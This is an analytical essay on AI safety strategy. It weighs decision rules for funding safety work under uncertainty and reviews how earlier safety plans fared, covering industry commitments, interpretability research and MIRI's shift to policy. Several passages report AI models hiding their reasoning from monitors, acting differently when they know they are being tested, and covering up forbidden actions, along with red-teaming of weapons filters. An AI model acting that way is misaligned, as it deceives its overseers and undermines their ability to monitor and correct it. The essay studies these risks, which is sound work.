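The earlier worked example measured only the chance of a good outcome, so work that makes a bad outcome less bad would have no value by that measure. To value such work, people have to decide how bad different failures are.

Suppose Mira and Tom agree that there is a 60% chance of a good future, a 38% chance of an empty one and a 2% chance of a terrible one full of suffering. They can fund either alignment research or fail-safe work. Alignment research would move one percentage point of probability from the empty future to the good one. Fail-safe work would move half a point from the terrible future to the empty one.

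Both give the empty future a value of 0 and the good one a value of 100. Mira gives the terrible future −100, while Tom gives it −1,000:

| | Alignment research | Fail-safe work | Alignment research that also causes near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Tom | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

Mira and Tom agree on every probability, but Mira prefers alignment research and Tom prefers fail-safe work. They would rank the two projects equally if the terrible future were twice as bad as the good one is good. In the last column, the research also moves a tenth of a point of probability from the empty future to the terrible one. This hardly changes how much Mira values the research, but for Tom it cancels the whole benefit.

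Baumann calls the choice between worst-case safety and alignment mainly a normative question. Sotala and Gloor argue that many value systems share an interest in preventing s-risks, and Mira does see some value in the fail-safe work, but people who agree that such work is worth doing can still disagree about whether it should come first.

Ethics affects the value of Matolcsi's trade in a different way. If an AI spares Earth and takes the rest of the reachable universe, someone who cares mainly about people alive today and their children keeps most of what they value, but someone who values all the happy lives that could have filled that universe loses nearly everything. Matolcsi accepts that his trade is a bad deal for someone with the second view, because people in the lucky worlds give up more planets than they save.

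Tom's choice depends on the facts as well as his ethics. If fail-safe work reduced the chance of a terrible future by only 0.05 points, he would value it at 0.5 and fund alignment research instead. Nobody has measured how much any of these proposals would reduce that chance.

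## What kept its value when earlier safety plans failed?

So far, nearly all estimates of what safety work would be worth after a failure have been rough judgements or invented numbers. But some safety plans have already failed, at least in part, and the people behind them have written about what they gave up and kept. Three of these are the plan that many AI safety researchers followed in 2024, the attempt to understand neural networks completely, and MIRI's research programme.

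### The plan of 2024

The series *Have we already lost?* (2026) reconstructs a plan for surviving advanced AI, as its author understood it in mid-2024. It had three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly through voluntary commitments by companies to pause if tests showed that their models had become too dangerous. A less attractive alternative was for one company to get many months ahead and spend its lead on safety.
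2. Build AI that could make researchers two or three times as productive, and develop methods that would get useful work out of AI at that level, even if they wouldn't work on anything stronger.
3. Turn this help into technical and policy solutions.

The last two steps are close to today's leading plan. The author thinks the third got the least effort, because many people hoped to improvise. One commenter objected that this was the plan of the people around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and that others in the field were working to keep other plans viable.

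People largely did what the plan required, and put a lot of effort into four things:

| Investment | Purpose | What was left by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Do research, pioneer the commitments, gain influence | A leading AI company with looser commitments |
| Evaluations | Build political will and trigger pauses | Tests and skilled testers, but no binding trigger |
| Alignment methods for current models | Get useful research out of AI | Methods that still mostly worked |
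| Early work on interpretability and similar programmes | Prepare problems for AI to work on later | Some tools, no breakthrough |

The voluntary commitments failed most clearly. Under the original proposal, test results would determine whether a company could keep building stronger models. *Have we already lost?*, whose author helped write that proposal, says that most companies then adopted weaker policies and that xAI had plausibly broken its own by early 2026. Even Anthropic, which pioneered these policies with METR, made its own much less strict. The plan depended on companies keeping burdensome promises that their rivals had not made.

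Anthropic now also publishes a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one set in February 2026, which was to develop an in-house method for finding ways past the company's chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders who look for such weaknesses for rewards. Anthropic met this goal in October, nearly three months early. Publishing goals can evidently lead to useful work, but the company can change them, and missing one does not oblige it to stop anything.

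The evaluations kept more of their value. METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, first published in March 2025, became some of the best evidence that AI was improving quickly. Their value as evidence did not depend on any company's promise to pause.

The same measurements were bad news for a plan that needed time. By April 2026 the author could not rule out almost complete automation of coding by 2028. The author also listed the US government's open hostility to "AI safety" as a setback, but that judgement was soon out of date. In September the same government signed the White House Accord, under which six companies later agreed to hire outside auditors. The arrangement is voluntary, so it could fail as the earlier commitments did, though it helps that the six companies made their promises together.

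The investment in Anthropic succeeded in one respect. In 2024 many people doubted the company could keep up with richer rivals, but two years later its best models were competitive with OpenAI's. However, the author thinks the company had also come to employ most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and that the field no longer really existed independently of it. Commenters called this an exaggeration. One thought it was false for governance and forecasting but plausible for technical work, because the most worrying behaviour often doesn't appear in the small models that outsiders can study. If so, many lines of technical research could now fail for the same reason, which is a serious mistake by Anthropic.

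The biggest positive surprise was how far improvised alignment methods had gone. *Have we already lost?* calls it plausible that many test results still carry over to real use. Models were bad at acting covertly, and their written reasoning was still fairly honest. By December, some of this looked less certain. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

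The plan relied on AI assistance, and that has worked where success is easy to measure. The plan required only that AI could work on problems with clear specifications or checkable answers, and the agents that Chen and colleagues tested could do that. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of help can be combined into a solution, which was the purpose of the neglected third step.

### Interpretability without full understanding

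Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete explanation of how a neural network works, by breaking the network into parts that people could understand and describing how those parts interact to produce behaviour. Arb Research counted this among the larger lines of safety research.

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account had proved difficult and Anthropic needed help with existing problems. The equivalent team at Google DeepMind had made much the same move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the Google DeepMind researchers were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, both their own and other people's. Most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reasoned at length and acted in complicated environments.

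Almost three years earlier, in January 2024, Anthropic's researchers had written about a basic difficulty with sparse autoencoders, whose "features" often correspond to concepts. In models with billions of parameters, they had found features that responded to the same idea in many languages. But Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) also describes tiny networks for recognising handwritten digits, which the researchers had expected to be easier to work with but found harder. The features looked meaningful, but there was no clear sign that they were the network's "true features" rather than clusters of similar images. To reproduce the network's activity accurately, the researchers needed either about as many features as there were images or many features active at once. They saw the same pattern in language models, where they could find interpretable features but could not show that they had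 found them all.

Researchers need a nearly complete list of what is inside a model to show that it has no hidden aim, but an incomplete list may be enough to find one that exists. So the team could lose hope of a complete list and still have tools for catching particular problems.

Several of those tools are still in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and presents a new version of them. Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a pattern of internal activity. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes how Lindsey's team used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misalignment in a test. When they subtracted the pattern associated with knowing it was being tested, the model misbehaved 8% of the time.

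A newer tool translates internal activity into ordinary language. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the method works as follows:

1. Researchers make two copies of the model they want to study.
2. The first copy receives a record of the model's internal activity and writes a description of it.
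3. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activity.
4. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

A sparse autoencoder also has to reconstruct the activity from a simpler description, but it uses a short list of features, while the new tool writes sentences that anyone can read. The training doesn't directly reward true sentences, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked important findings with other methods. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

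Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools to check deployed models, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind found that its interpretability researchers' skills and tastes also transferred well to neglected problems outside their old field.

The team also wants to know how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues at the same company reported a more encouraging result in May, when training on ethical advice reduced misbehaviour in very different situations. Both findings can be true, since some training can carry over well even if most does not. But the leading plan requires developers to know in advance which kind they are using.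 If they often don't, a correction that passes its tests may leave the problem in place in other situations.

The new approach has a similar weakness. Google's researchers measure their progress with "proxy tasks", tests on current models that stand in for their real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports this but objects that the researchers never explain how they would notice if a proxy stopped reflecting progress towards that goal. A team working towards 18-month results may also have less to offer during a long halt, when a deeper theory would be most useful.

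It may also be too early to call the old goal a failure. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied some of the networks that first convinced the field it needed tools like sparse autoencoders. Individual neurons in those networks seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, so most researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together and that someone has to untangle them first. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image model made sense. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them are easy to interpret.

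*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), finds that neurons in language models are also predictable and that people can describe them concisely. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and people could understand most neurons without knowing everything a network might do. But if he is right, the mistake was to assume that networks need untangling, and the earlier work on individual neurons could become valuable again.

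### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI has changed its strategy several times. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on the mathematical theory of agents, and from 2017 on a new programme that involved much more engineering.

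In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI then spent about two years looking for something better. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

MIRI called its engineering programme a failure, rather than its theory work. The theory team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. But MIRI had lost confidence that any technical research, including its own, would solve alignment in time.

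MIRI had also become more hopeful about governments. It had previously thought an international agreement to stop AI development would be so difficult that a technical solution seemed more likely. In 2023, politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a shutdown was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the Senate majority leader opened a forum on AI by asking participants for their probability of doom. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) qualifies the resulting hope with "relatively speaking", and the strategy update says that policy efforts are still very unlikely to save anyone.

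The theory's remaining value is mostly a set of well-defined problems. In 2015 MIRI researchers and a colleague described the problem of designing an agent that is useful but does not resist shutdown. Thornley's work on agents that are neutral about how long they run is an attempt to solve that problem. Few people work on the theory, and it has not produced a method companies could use to align a frontier model.

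Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run, and wanted it to use its experience with theory to develop frameworks for safety standards. Some of MIRI's technical work did move in a similar direction. Later that year, MIRI listed "technical governance research" among its priorities, and the team that does this research produced Barnett and Scher's study of the off switch. The strategy update had already recommended building an off switch if governments were not ready for a moratorium.

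A commenter on the update questioned whether the theory had received a fair trial. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the central problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Their lack of success is therefore weak evidence that a different approach would fail. This is a good reason to fund a few people with unusual ideas, but little reason to expect them to finish in time.

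Another commenter saw a risk in MIRI's new strategy of telling everyone that alignment is hard. If the next few years bring apparent progress, MIRI may lose credibility even if the progress is an illusion. Others replied that MIRI should say what it believes and accept the consequences if it turns out to be wrong. That is reasonable, but if alignment failed without anyone noticing, people would still be least likely to believe warnings of danger when those warnings were correct.

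### What the cases have in common

The parts of earlier safety plans that lasted were those people could use without believing in the plan. A regulator can use an evaluation without trusting a company's promise to pause, and an auditor can use a sparse autoencoder without expecting to understand the whole network. This supports funding work that produces tests, tools and clear statements of problems, even as part of an ambitious programme that will probably fail.

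Such leftovers can change which programme looks best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ambitious programme has a 10% chance of success, which would be worth 20 points, and otherwise leaves tools worth 1 point. Its expected value is

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9.

Someone who forgot to count the tools would value the research at only 2.0. But if the same researchers could build tools worth 3 points by aiming for them directly, they should do that instead. Nobody knows whether aiming directly for tools would have been better in interpretability, because researchers who wanted only useful tools might never have developed sparse autoencoders.

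Changing plans also took a long time. MIRI needed about two years to find a new strategy after it lost hope in the old one, and Anthropic's team changed its priorities almost three years after it wrote about the missing "true features". Under Greenblatt's Plan C, the leading company is only two to nine months ahead. If it started looking for another plan only after the leading one failed, it could use up its whole lead on the search.

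Three cases are very few. Even if only 37% of failed plans left anything useful behind, there would be about a 5% chance that three plans chosen at random all did. These three were also not chosen at random, since people are less likely to still be writing about a plan that left nothing behind. Most of the judgements also come from people assessing their own work or field. Researchers who have just changed direction have reason to say both that their old skills transferred well and that the old direction was a dead end.

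These failures did little damage, which is their most important difference from a failure of the leading plan. People noticed them and had years to find new uses for what was left. The cases don't show what would keep its value after a failure that went unnoticed or left no time to regroup. Much of what survived from interpretability is also now part of the leading plan, because companies use it to audit and correct their models, so those tools would need yet another use if the plan failed. Work on the shutdown problem depends less on that plan, since an agent that accepts being switched off would be useful whether or not it was aligned.

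## Should one choose the highest expected value or the most robust option?

An AI that accepts being switched off could be useful whether or not it is aligned, so people who disagree about the leading plan's chances of success could still agree to work on building such an AI. This work is a robust option, meaning one that does acceptably well in many possible worlds, even if it is best in none. Robust options are attractive under deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them. But choosing a robust option can mean giving up work with a higher expected value.

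### Four rules applied to the same table

The earlier worked example gave four kinds of extra safety work an invented gain in each of four worlds, in percentage points added to the chance of a good outcome. There are several rules for choosing among them:

- *Expected value*: choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average gain, as before.
- *Worst case*, or "maximin": find each option's lowest gain, and choose the option whose lowest gain is highest.
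- *Minimax regret*: find each option's largest regret, and choose the option for which it is smallest. The regret of an option in a world is the best gain available there minus the option's own gain.
- *Robust satisficing*: decide what gain is good enough, and choose the option that reaches it in the most worlds.

Only the first rule needs a probability for each world. A funder who chose a capacity to halt AI development has a regret of 3.5 in the middle world, where halting gains 0.5 points and research gains 4. This is the largest regret halting can bring. A funder who chose research has a regret of 5 in a noticed failure, where research gains nothing and halting would have gained 5.

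| Extra work | Expected value | Lowest gain | Largest regret | Worlds with a gain of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More of the leading research | 1.00 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Capacity to halt AI development | 0.95 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Independent tests for hidden failure | 0.85 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Emergency response | 0.525 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Research is the best option by expected value, and halting is the best by minimax regret. Under robust satisficing, emergency response is best if half a point is good enough, even though it has the lowest expected value of the four options. If the threshold is 3 points, emergency response never reaches it and the other three tie.

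Three options tie at 0 under the worst-case rule, and doing nothing would tie with them. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which is about models that combine the climate and the economy, says this rule's choices are often too conservative and presents minimax regret as an alternative.

Part of the trouble is that the rule compares gains. Suppose that without extra work the chance of a good outcome is 95% in the easy world, 70% in the middle world, 30% in a noticed failure and 5% in an unnoticed one. Every option then does worst in an unnoticed failure. Tests raise the chance there to 8%, more than any other option does, so tests are the best choice under the worst-case rule. Someone could therefore justify any of the four options by choosing a suitable rule.

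### What a mixture costs

A funder can also divide the money. If each kind of work does good in proportion to its funding, an even split between research and halting has a largest regret of 3 and an expected value of 0.975. Compared with research alone, this lowers the largest regret by 2 points and the expected value by only 0.025. The split that minimizes the largest regret is roughly 28% research, 52% halting and 20% tests, with a largest regret of about 2.4 and an expected value of 0.94.

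Hedging gives up so little only because research and halting have almost the same expected value. If research gained 12 points in the middle world instead of 4, its expected value would be 3.00, and the even split would give up about 1 point of expected value.

The split also protects a funder who has misjudged how likely the plan is to fail:

| Probability that the plan fails | Research | Halting | Even split |
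|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.50 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 1.47 | 1.07 |

These figures assume that noticed and unnoticed failures are equally likely. If the chance of failure is 40% and every failure would go unnoticed, the value of the split drops to 0.475. Adding tests as an equal third share prevents most of this drop. The three-way split is worth between 0.80 and 1.07, whatever proportion of failures people notice.

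### Robust Decision Making

Real planners have to consider far more than four worlds. Around 2000, researchers at RAND developed a method for such problems called Robust Decision Making. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

Planners who forecast first have to agree on the probabilities before they can work out the best option. Mengesha argues that under deep uncertainty this leads either to gridlock, because people never agree on the assumptions, or to overconfidence, because they plan for a future that does not arrive. Robust Decision Making starts from the options instead:

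1. The people involved list their goals, their options and what they are unsure about, and analysts build a model that connects these.
2. A computer runs the model many times, trying each option in a wide range of plausible futures.
3. The analysts search the results for the conditions that make each option fail.
4. They show the decision-makers the trade-offs, including how likely those conditions would have to be to change the choice.
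5. Everyone uses this to design better options, and the process starts again. The new options often include "signposts", events that trigger a prepared change of course.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical assessment of the method, describes an early example. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for cleaner technology and a combination of the two, measuring each policy's regret under 1,611 sets of assumptions representing possible futures. The combination did better than the tax alone if severe climate damage and an economy that departs from textbook assumptions about learning and economies of scale were both at least moderately likely. People could disagree a good deal about both probabilities and still choose the same policy.

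This method still uses probabilities, but only at the end, and people need to settle them only as precisely as the choice requires. The break-even point in the worked example similarly shows how much precision is needed. Two funders who put the chance of failure at 50% and 80% can both choose halting over research without resolving their disagreement, because both estimates are on the same side of it.

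The climate study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) combines the two approaches. It takes 100 model structures from published research, averages over the uncertain numbers inside each one, and then looks for the policy whose largest regret across the models is smallest. Accounting for the disagreement between models favours faster cuts in emissions. AI safety planners could divide their uncertainties in the same way. It makes sense to average over how often audits miss a fault, because planners have some data from tests in which researchers planted one. Regret may be the better guide to whether the leading plan will work, since they have very little data on that.

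Signposts would also suit AI safety. A funder could pay mostly for research now, prepare the means to halt, and switch to halting if audits keep finding the same fault after retraining. But if the alignment plan fails unnoticed, the audits will find nothing, so this strategy works only if someone has also paid for independent tests.

Mengesha recommends Robust Decision Making for AI companies' safety policies but does not carry out such an analysis. The first step would be difficult because nobody has a tested model of how safety funding changes the chance of a catastrophe, whereas climate researchers have decades of models linking policies to results. Mogensen and Thorstad also point out that the method is too new for anyone to have seen the long-run effects of decisions made with it.

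### What scenario exercises have delivered

Planners without a good model can still compare their options across a few written scenarios. Convergence Analysis proposes this for AI governance because forecasts about AI have done badly. In one large survey, AI experts disagreed widely, and their answers changed with the wording of the question. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, according to one analysis. In another tournament, experts and skilled forecasters debated the risk of extinction from AI for months without coming closer to agreement.

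Three levels of alignment difficulty and three dates for AGI make nine scenarios, which is manageable by hand, but the number grows quickly as features are added. A study of EU competition law used a few more features and got 486 combinations, so its researchers mostly judged the features one at a time.

Scenario planning still requires probabilities. Convergence Analysis accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so someone has to decide which scenarios are more likely. It therefore presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting and a way to find out which questions are worth forecasting.

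An older exercise by Anthropic, described by Convergence Analysis, did identify a robust option. Anthropic considered optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard alignment is, and argued that better ways of telling how safe a system is would help in all three. For example, people can use them to show that a system is safe if alignment is easy, or to convince others that alignment is hopeless if it is. The worked example gives tests no value in the easy world, which may be too low if a trustworthy test would let people benefit from a safe system sooner.

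The UK's Government Office for Science has published a more official set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It updates a 2023 set that government departments have used to stress-test their policies. For the original set, the office combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, and experts chose the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13 by vote. The new set uses six uncertainties and again has five scenarios. In the most extreme, "Take-Off", misaligned systems pose severe risks while racing developers neglect safety.

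GO-Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios, and it leaves out UK government action so that departments can test their own policies. The scenarios are useful as a shared test, but they don't show which policy is most robust until someone runs it. Counting the scenarios in which a policy does well would not give its odds of success, because the experts chose the original five for their variety and the real future may combine elements of several.

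The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, presents five scenarios in *The future of AI*, each with two endings. They are based mainly on whether AI rapidly speeds up its own development and whether one actor or several control the most advanced systems. In the "Plateau" scenario, AI progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. That has not happened, and progress has if anything sped up. In its general lessons, CFG warns that oversight methods such as human feedback may fall short as models improve. That is a reason to prepare for the leading plan to fail, but like GO-Science, CFG leaves policymakers to test particular measures themselves.

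An official set of scenarios can also narrow people's thinking. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) describes how this happened at the US Department of Defense. All the armed services had to negotiate and approve its planning scenarios, which was slow and expensive. Afterwards nobody wanted to reopen them, so planners stopped considering any uncertainty the scenarios left out. GO-Science risks the same problem because it wants its set to be a shared baseline across government, although it did rewrite the evidence behind the scenarios for the new edition.

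### The case for expected value

Supporters of expected value can accept much of the case for variety. If each further unit of the same work adds half as much as the last, as assumed earlier, diminishing returns justify doing some of each kind, even without a special rule favoring robustness.

People who favor the option with the highest expected value can also reject the comparison with investing. Investors accept a lower average return in exchange for less variation because losing their savings would hurt them more than doubling their savings would help. But if the future can only be good or bad, all that matters is the chance that it is good, which is what the worked example measures. Disliking risk is then no reason to accept a lower chance of a good future. It could be a reason if some bad futures are much worse than others, but otherwise the case for robustness has to rest on doubts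 about the probabilities.

Another problem with minimax regret is that its choice depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a specialised test that gains 4.5 points in an unnoticed failure and nothing anywhere else. Its largest regret is 5, so the rule does not choose it. But adding it to the list raises halting's largest regret from 3.5 to 4.5, while emergency response's stays at 4. The rule now picks emergency response instead of halting because of an option that the funder will not buy. Expected value still picks research.

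Mogensen and Thorstad think this counts strongly against measuring robustness by regret. They prefer robust satisficing with a fixed bar, because adding an option does not change whether the others reach it. They also think a fixed bar suits catastrophes better, because an unavoidable disaster is still a disaster even though it leaves nobody with anything to regret.

Hedging for its own sake can lead to more deaths. If a bad outcome would kill all eight billion people, giving up 0.025 points of expected value amounts to two million deaths on average. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which playing safe is certain to do harm. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but also does a little damage, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The two risky projects are linked so that exactly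 one of them will succeed. If Rio and Renzo each dislike the risk of achieving nothing, both choose the safe project, and together they save four lives and do the damage twice. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have been certain to save four lives and would have done no damage.

Something similar could happen in AI safety. Two funders who both chose emergency response because it helps in the most worlds would together gain about 0.79 points. If one instead funded research and the other halting, each would be more likely to achieve nothing, but together they would gain 1.95 points.

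### How far to trust the probabilities

The main reply is that these calculations rely on numbers nobody really knows. *How to think about an uncertain future* accepts expected-value calculations for comparing health charities backed by good evidence, but argues that such calculations are often the wrong tool for more uncertain questions. More precisely, Mogensen and Thorstad warn that the best policy according to someone's best-guess probabilities may be terrible according to other probabilities that the evidence does not rule out.

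They quote the philosopher John Broome's answer, which is to keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". This is good advice if small errors in the probabilities do little damage. In the worked example, raising the chance of failure from 40% to just over 41% reverses the ranking of research and halting. The ranking reverses so easily because the two are almost equally good at that point, so choosing the wrong one loses very little. At 45%, a funder who wrongly chose research would lose about 0.16 points. Large errors do more damage. If the true figure were 60%, choosing research would lose 0.80 points, and the even split would lose half as much.

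Informed people do disagree by that much, so the even split looks sensible here, including to someone who wants the highest expected value but has little confidence in their own estimate. Strictly, if that person can settle on an average of the estimates, they should choose the single option that does best on that average. The split appeals more to people who think the evidence does not justify any single figure.

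Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a way to choose without settling on a single probability estimate. They imagine a committee whose members each hold a different estimate that the evidence allows. Each member approves every option whose expected value is good enough on their estimate, and the option with the most approvals wins. Suppose the members' estimates of the probability of failure range from 10% to 60%, and an expected value of at least 0.8 points is good enough. Members with estimates up to 52% approve research, and those with estimates of about 34% or more approve halting. All of them approve the even split, so it wins.

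Letting members approve several options avoids splitting the vote. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of voters prefer a mixture of taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone. If someone offers two versions of the mixture and each voter may choose only one, the 60% could divide evenly between them and the tax would win.

A critic can object that counting committee members is just another way of assigning probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad tentatively reply that if the evidence supports only a range of estimates, no member has the one correct estimate, so the count is not a probability of being right. They are not sure that readers will find this persuasive.

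The objection is harder to escape if someone counts possible worlds, since exactly one of them is actual. Weighting the four worlds in the example equally gives each a probability of 25%, which raises the chance of failure from 40% to 50% and makes halting the best choice. The count also depends on how people divide up the worlds. Splitting the middle world into a slightly hard version and a very hard one could add a world where research succeeds, even though no one has learned anything new.

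Mengesha argues for robustness but says that prevention still has the highest expected value for existential risk. He asks where extra effort does the most good once people accept that prevention will sometimes fail. That is also a question about expected value, and much of the apparent conflict between the two approaches disappears if the calculation includes the chance that prevention fails.

### One donor, one researcher and the whole field

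Even if a field should spread its effort, not every member has to spread theirs. The Ethical Economist, a blog, points out that most donors give too little to fill a charity's budget, so their last pound does about as much good as their first, and they should usually give everything to the best option they can find. Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences...*, reaches the same conclusion for a single donation, and argues that disliking risk does not justify splitting it if the donor's aims are purely altruistic.

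Greaves and colleagues explain why splitting is tempting anyway. They imagine Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give and thinks each of two charities has a 50% chance of doing no good. Splitting the money lowers the chance that he achieves nothing from 50% to 25%. But he expects one charity to do slightly more good, so splitting also lowers the good he can expect to do. The split makes sense only if he cares about the risk to his own contribution, which is different from caring about how well people's lives go.

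This advice can go wrong if everyone follows it. Suppose four donors in the worked example have one unit each and can't see what the others are funding. All four fund research, and because each unit gains half as much as the one before, they gain 1.875 points in total. If each had funded a different kind of work, they would have gained 3.325. Each donor should therefore look for the best use of the next unit given what others already fund, which requires funders to publish their plans. Perhaps for related reasons, Bayesian Investor Blog (2015) treats giving to one charity as a good presumption but expects the value of diversity among organisations working on AGI risk to override it sometimes. A large funder has less choice about whether to diversify, since its own money is enough to cause diminishing returns.

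Researchers have even more reason to specialise. Someone who spends a quarter of the week on each of four problems may never become good at any of them, and a new line of work may achieve little until several people work on it full-time. Skill also matters more than the small differences in the worked example. A researcher should prepare for a halt if they are 6% more productive at it than at the leading research, or build tests if they are 18% more productive at that. Few people know the value of each kind of work that precisely, but many know which they are better at.

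Disagreement provides some of the variety the field needs. If optimists fund research and pessimists fund the capacity to halt, the field is hedged even though nobody is trying to hedge it. This works less well if the people with the most money share the same view, or if one company employs a large share of the most skilled researchers and sets their priorities. Someone then needs to fund the neglected options deliberately.
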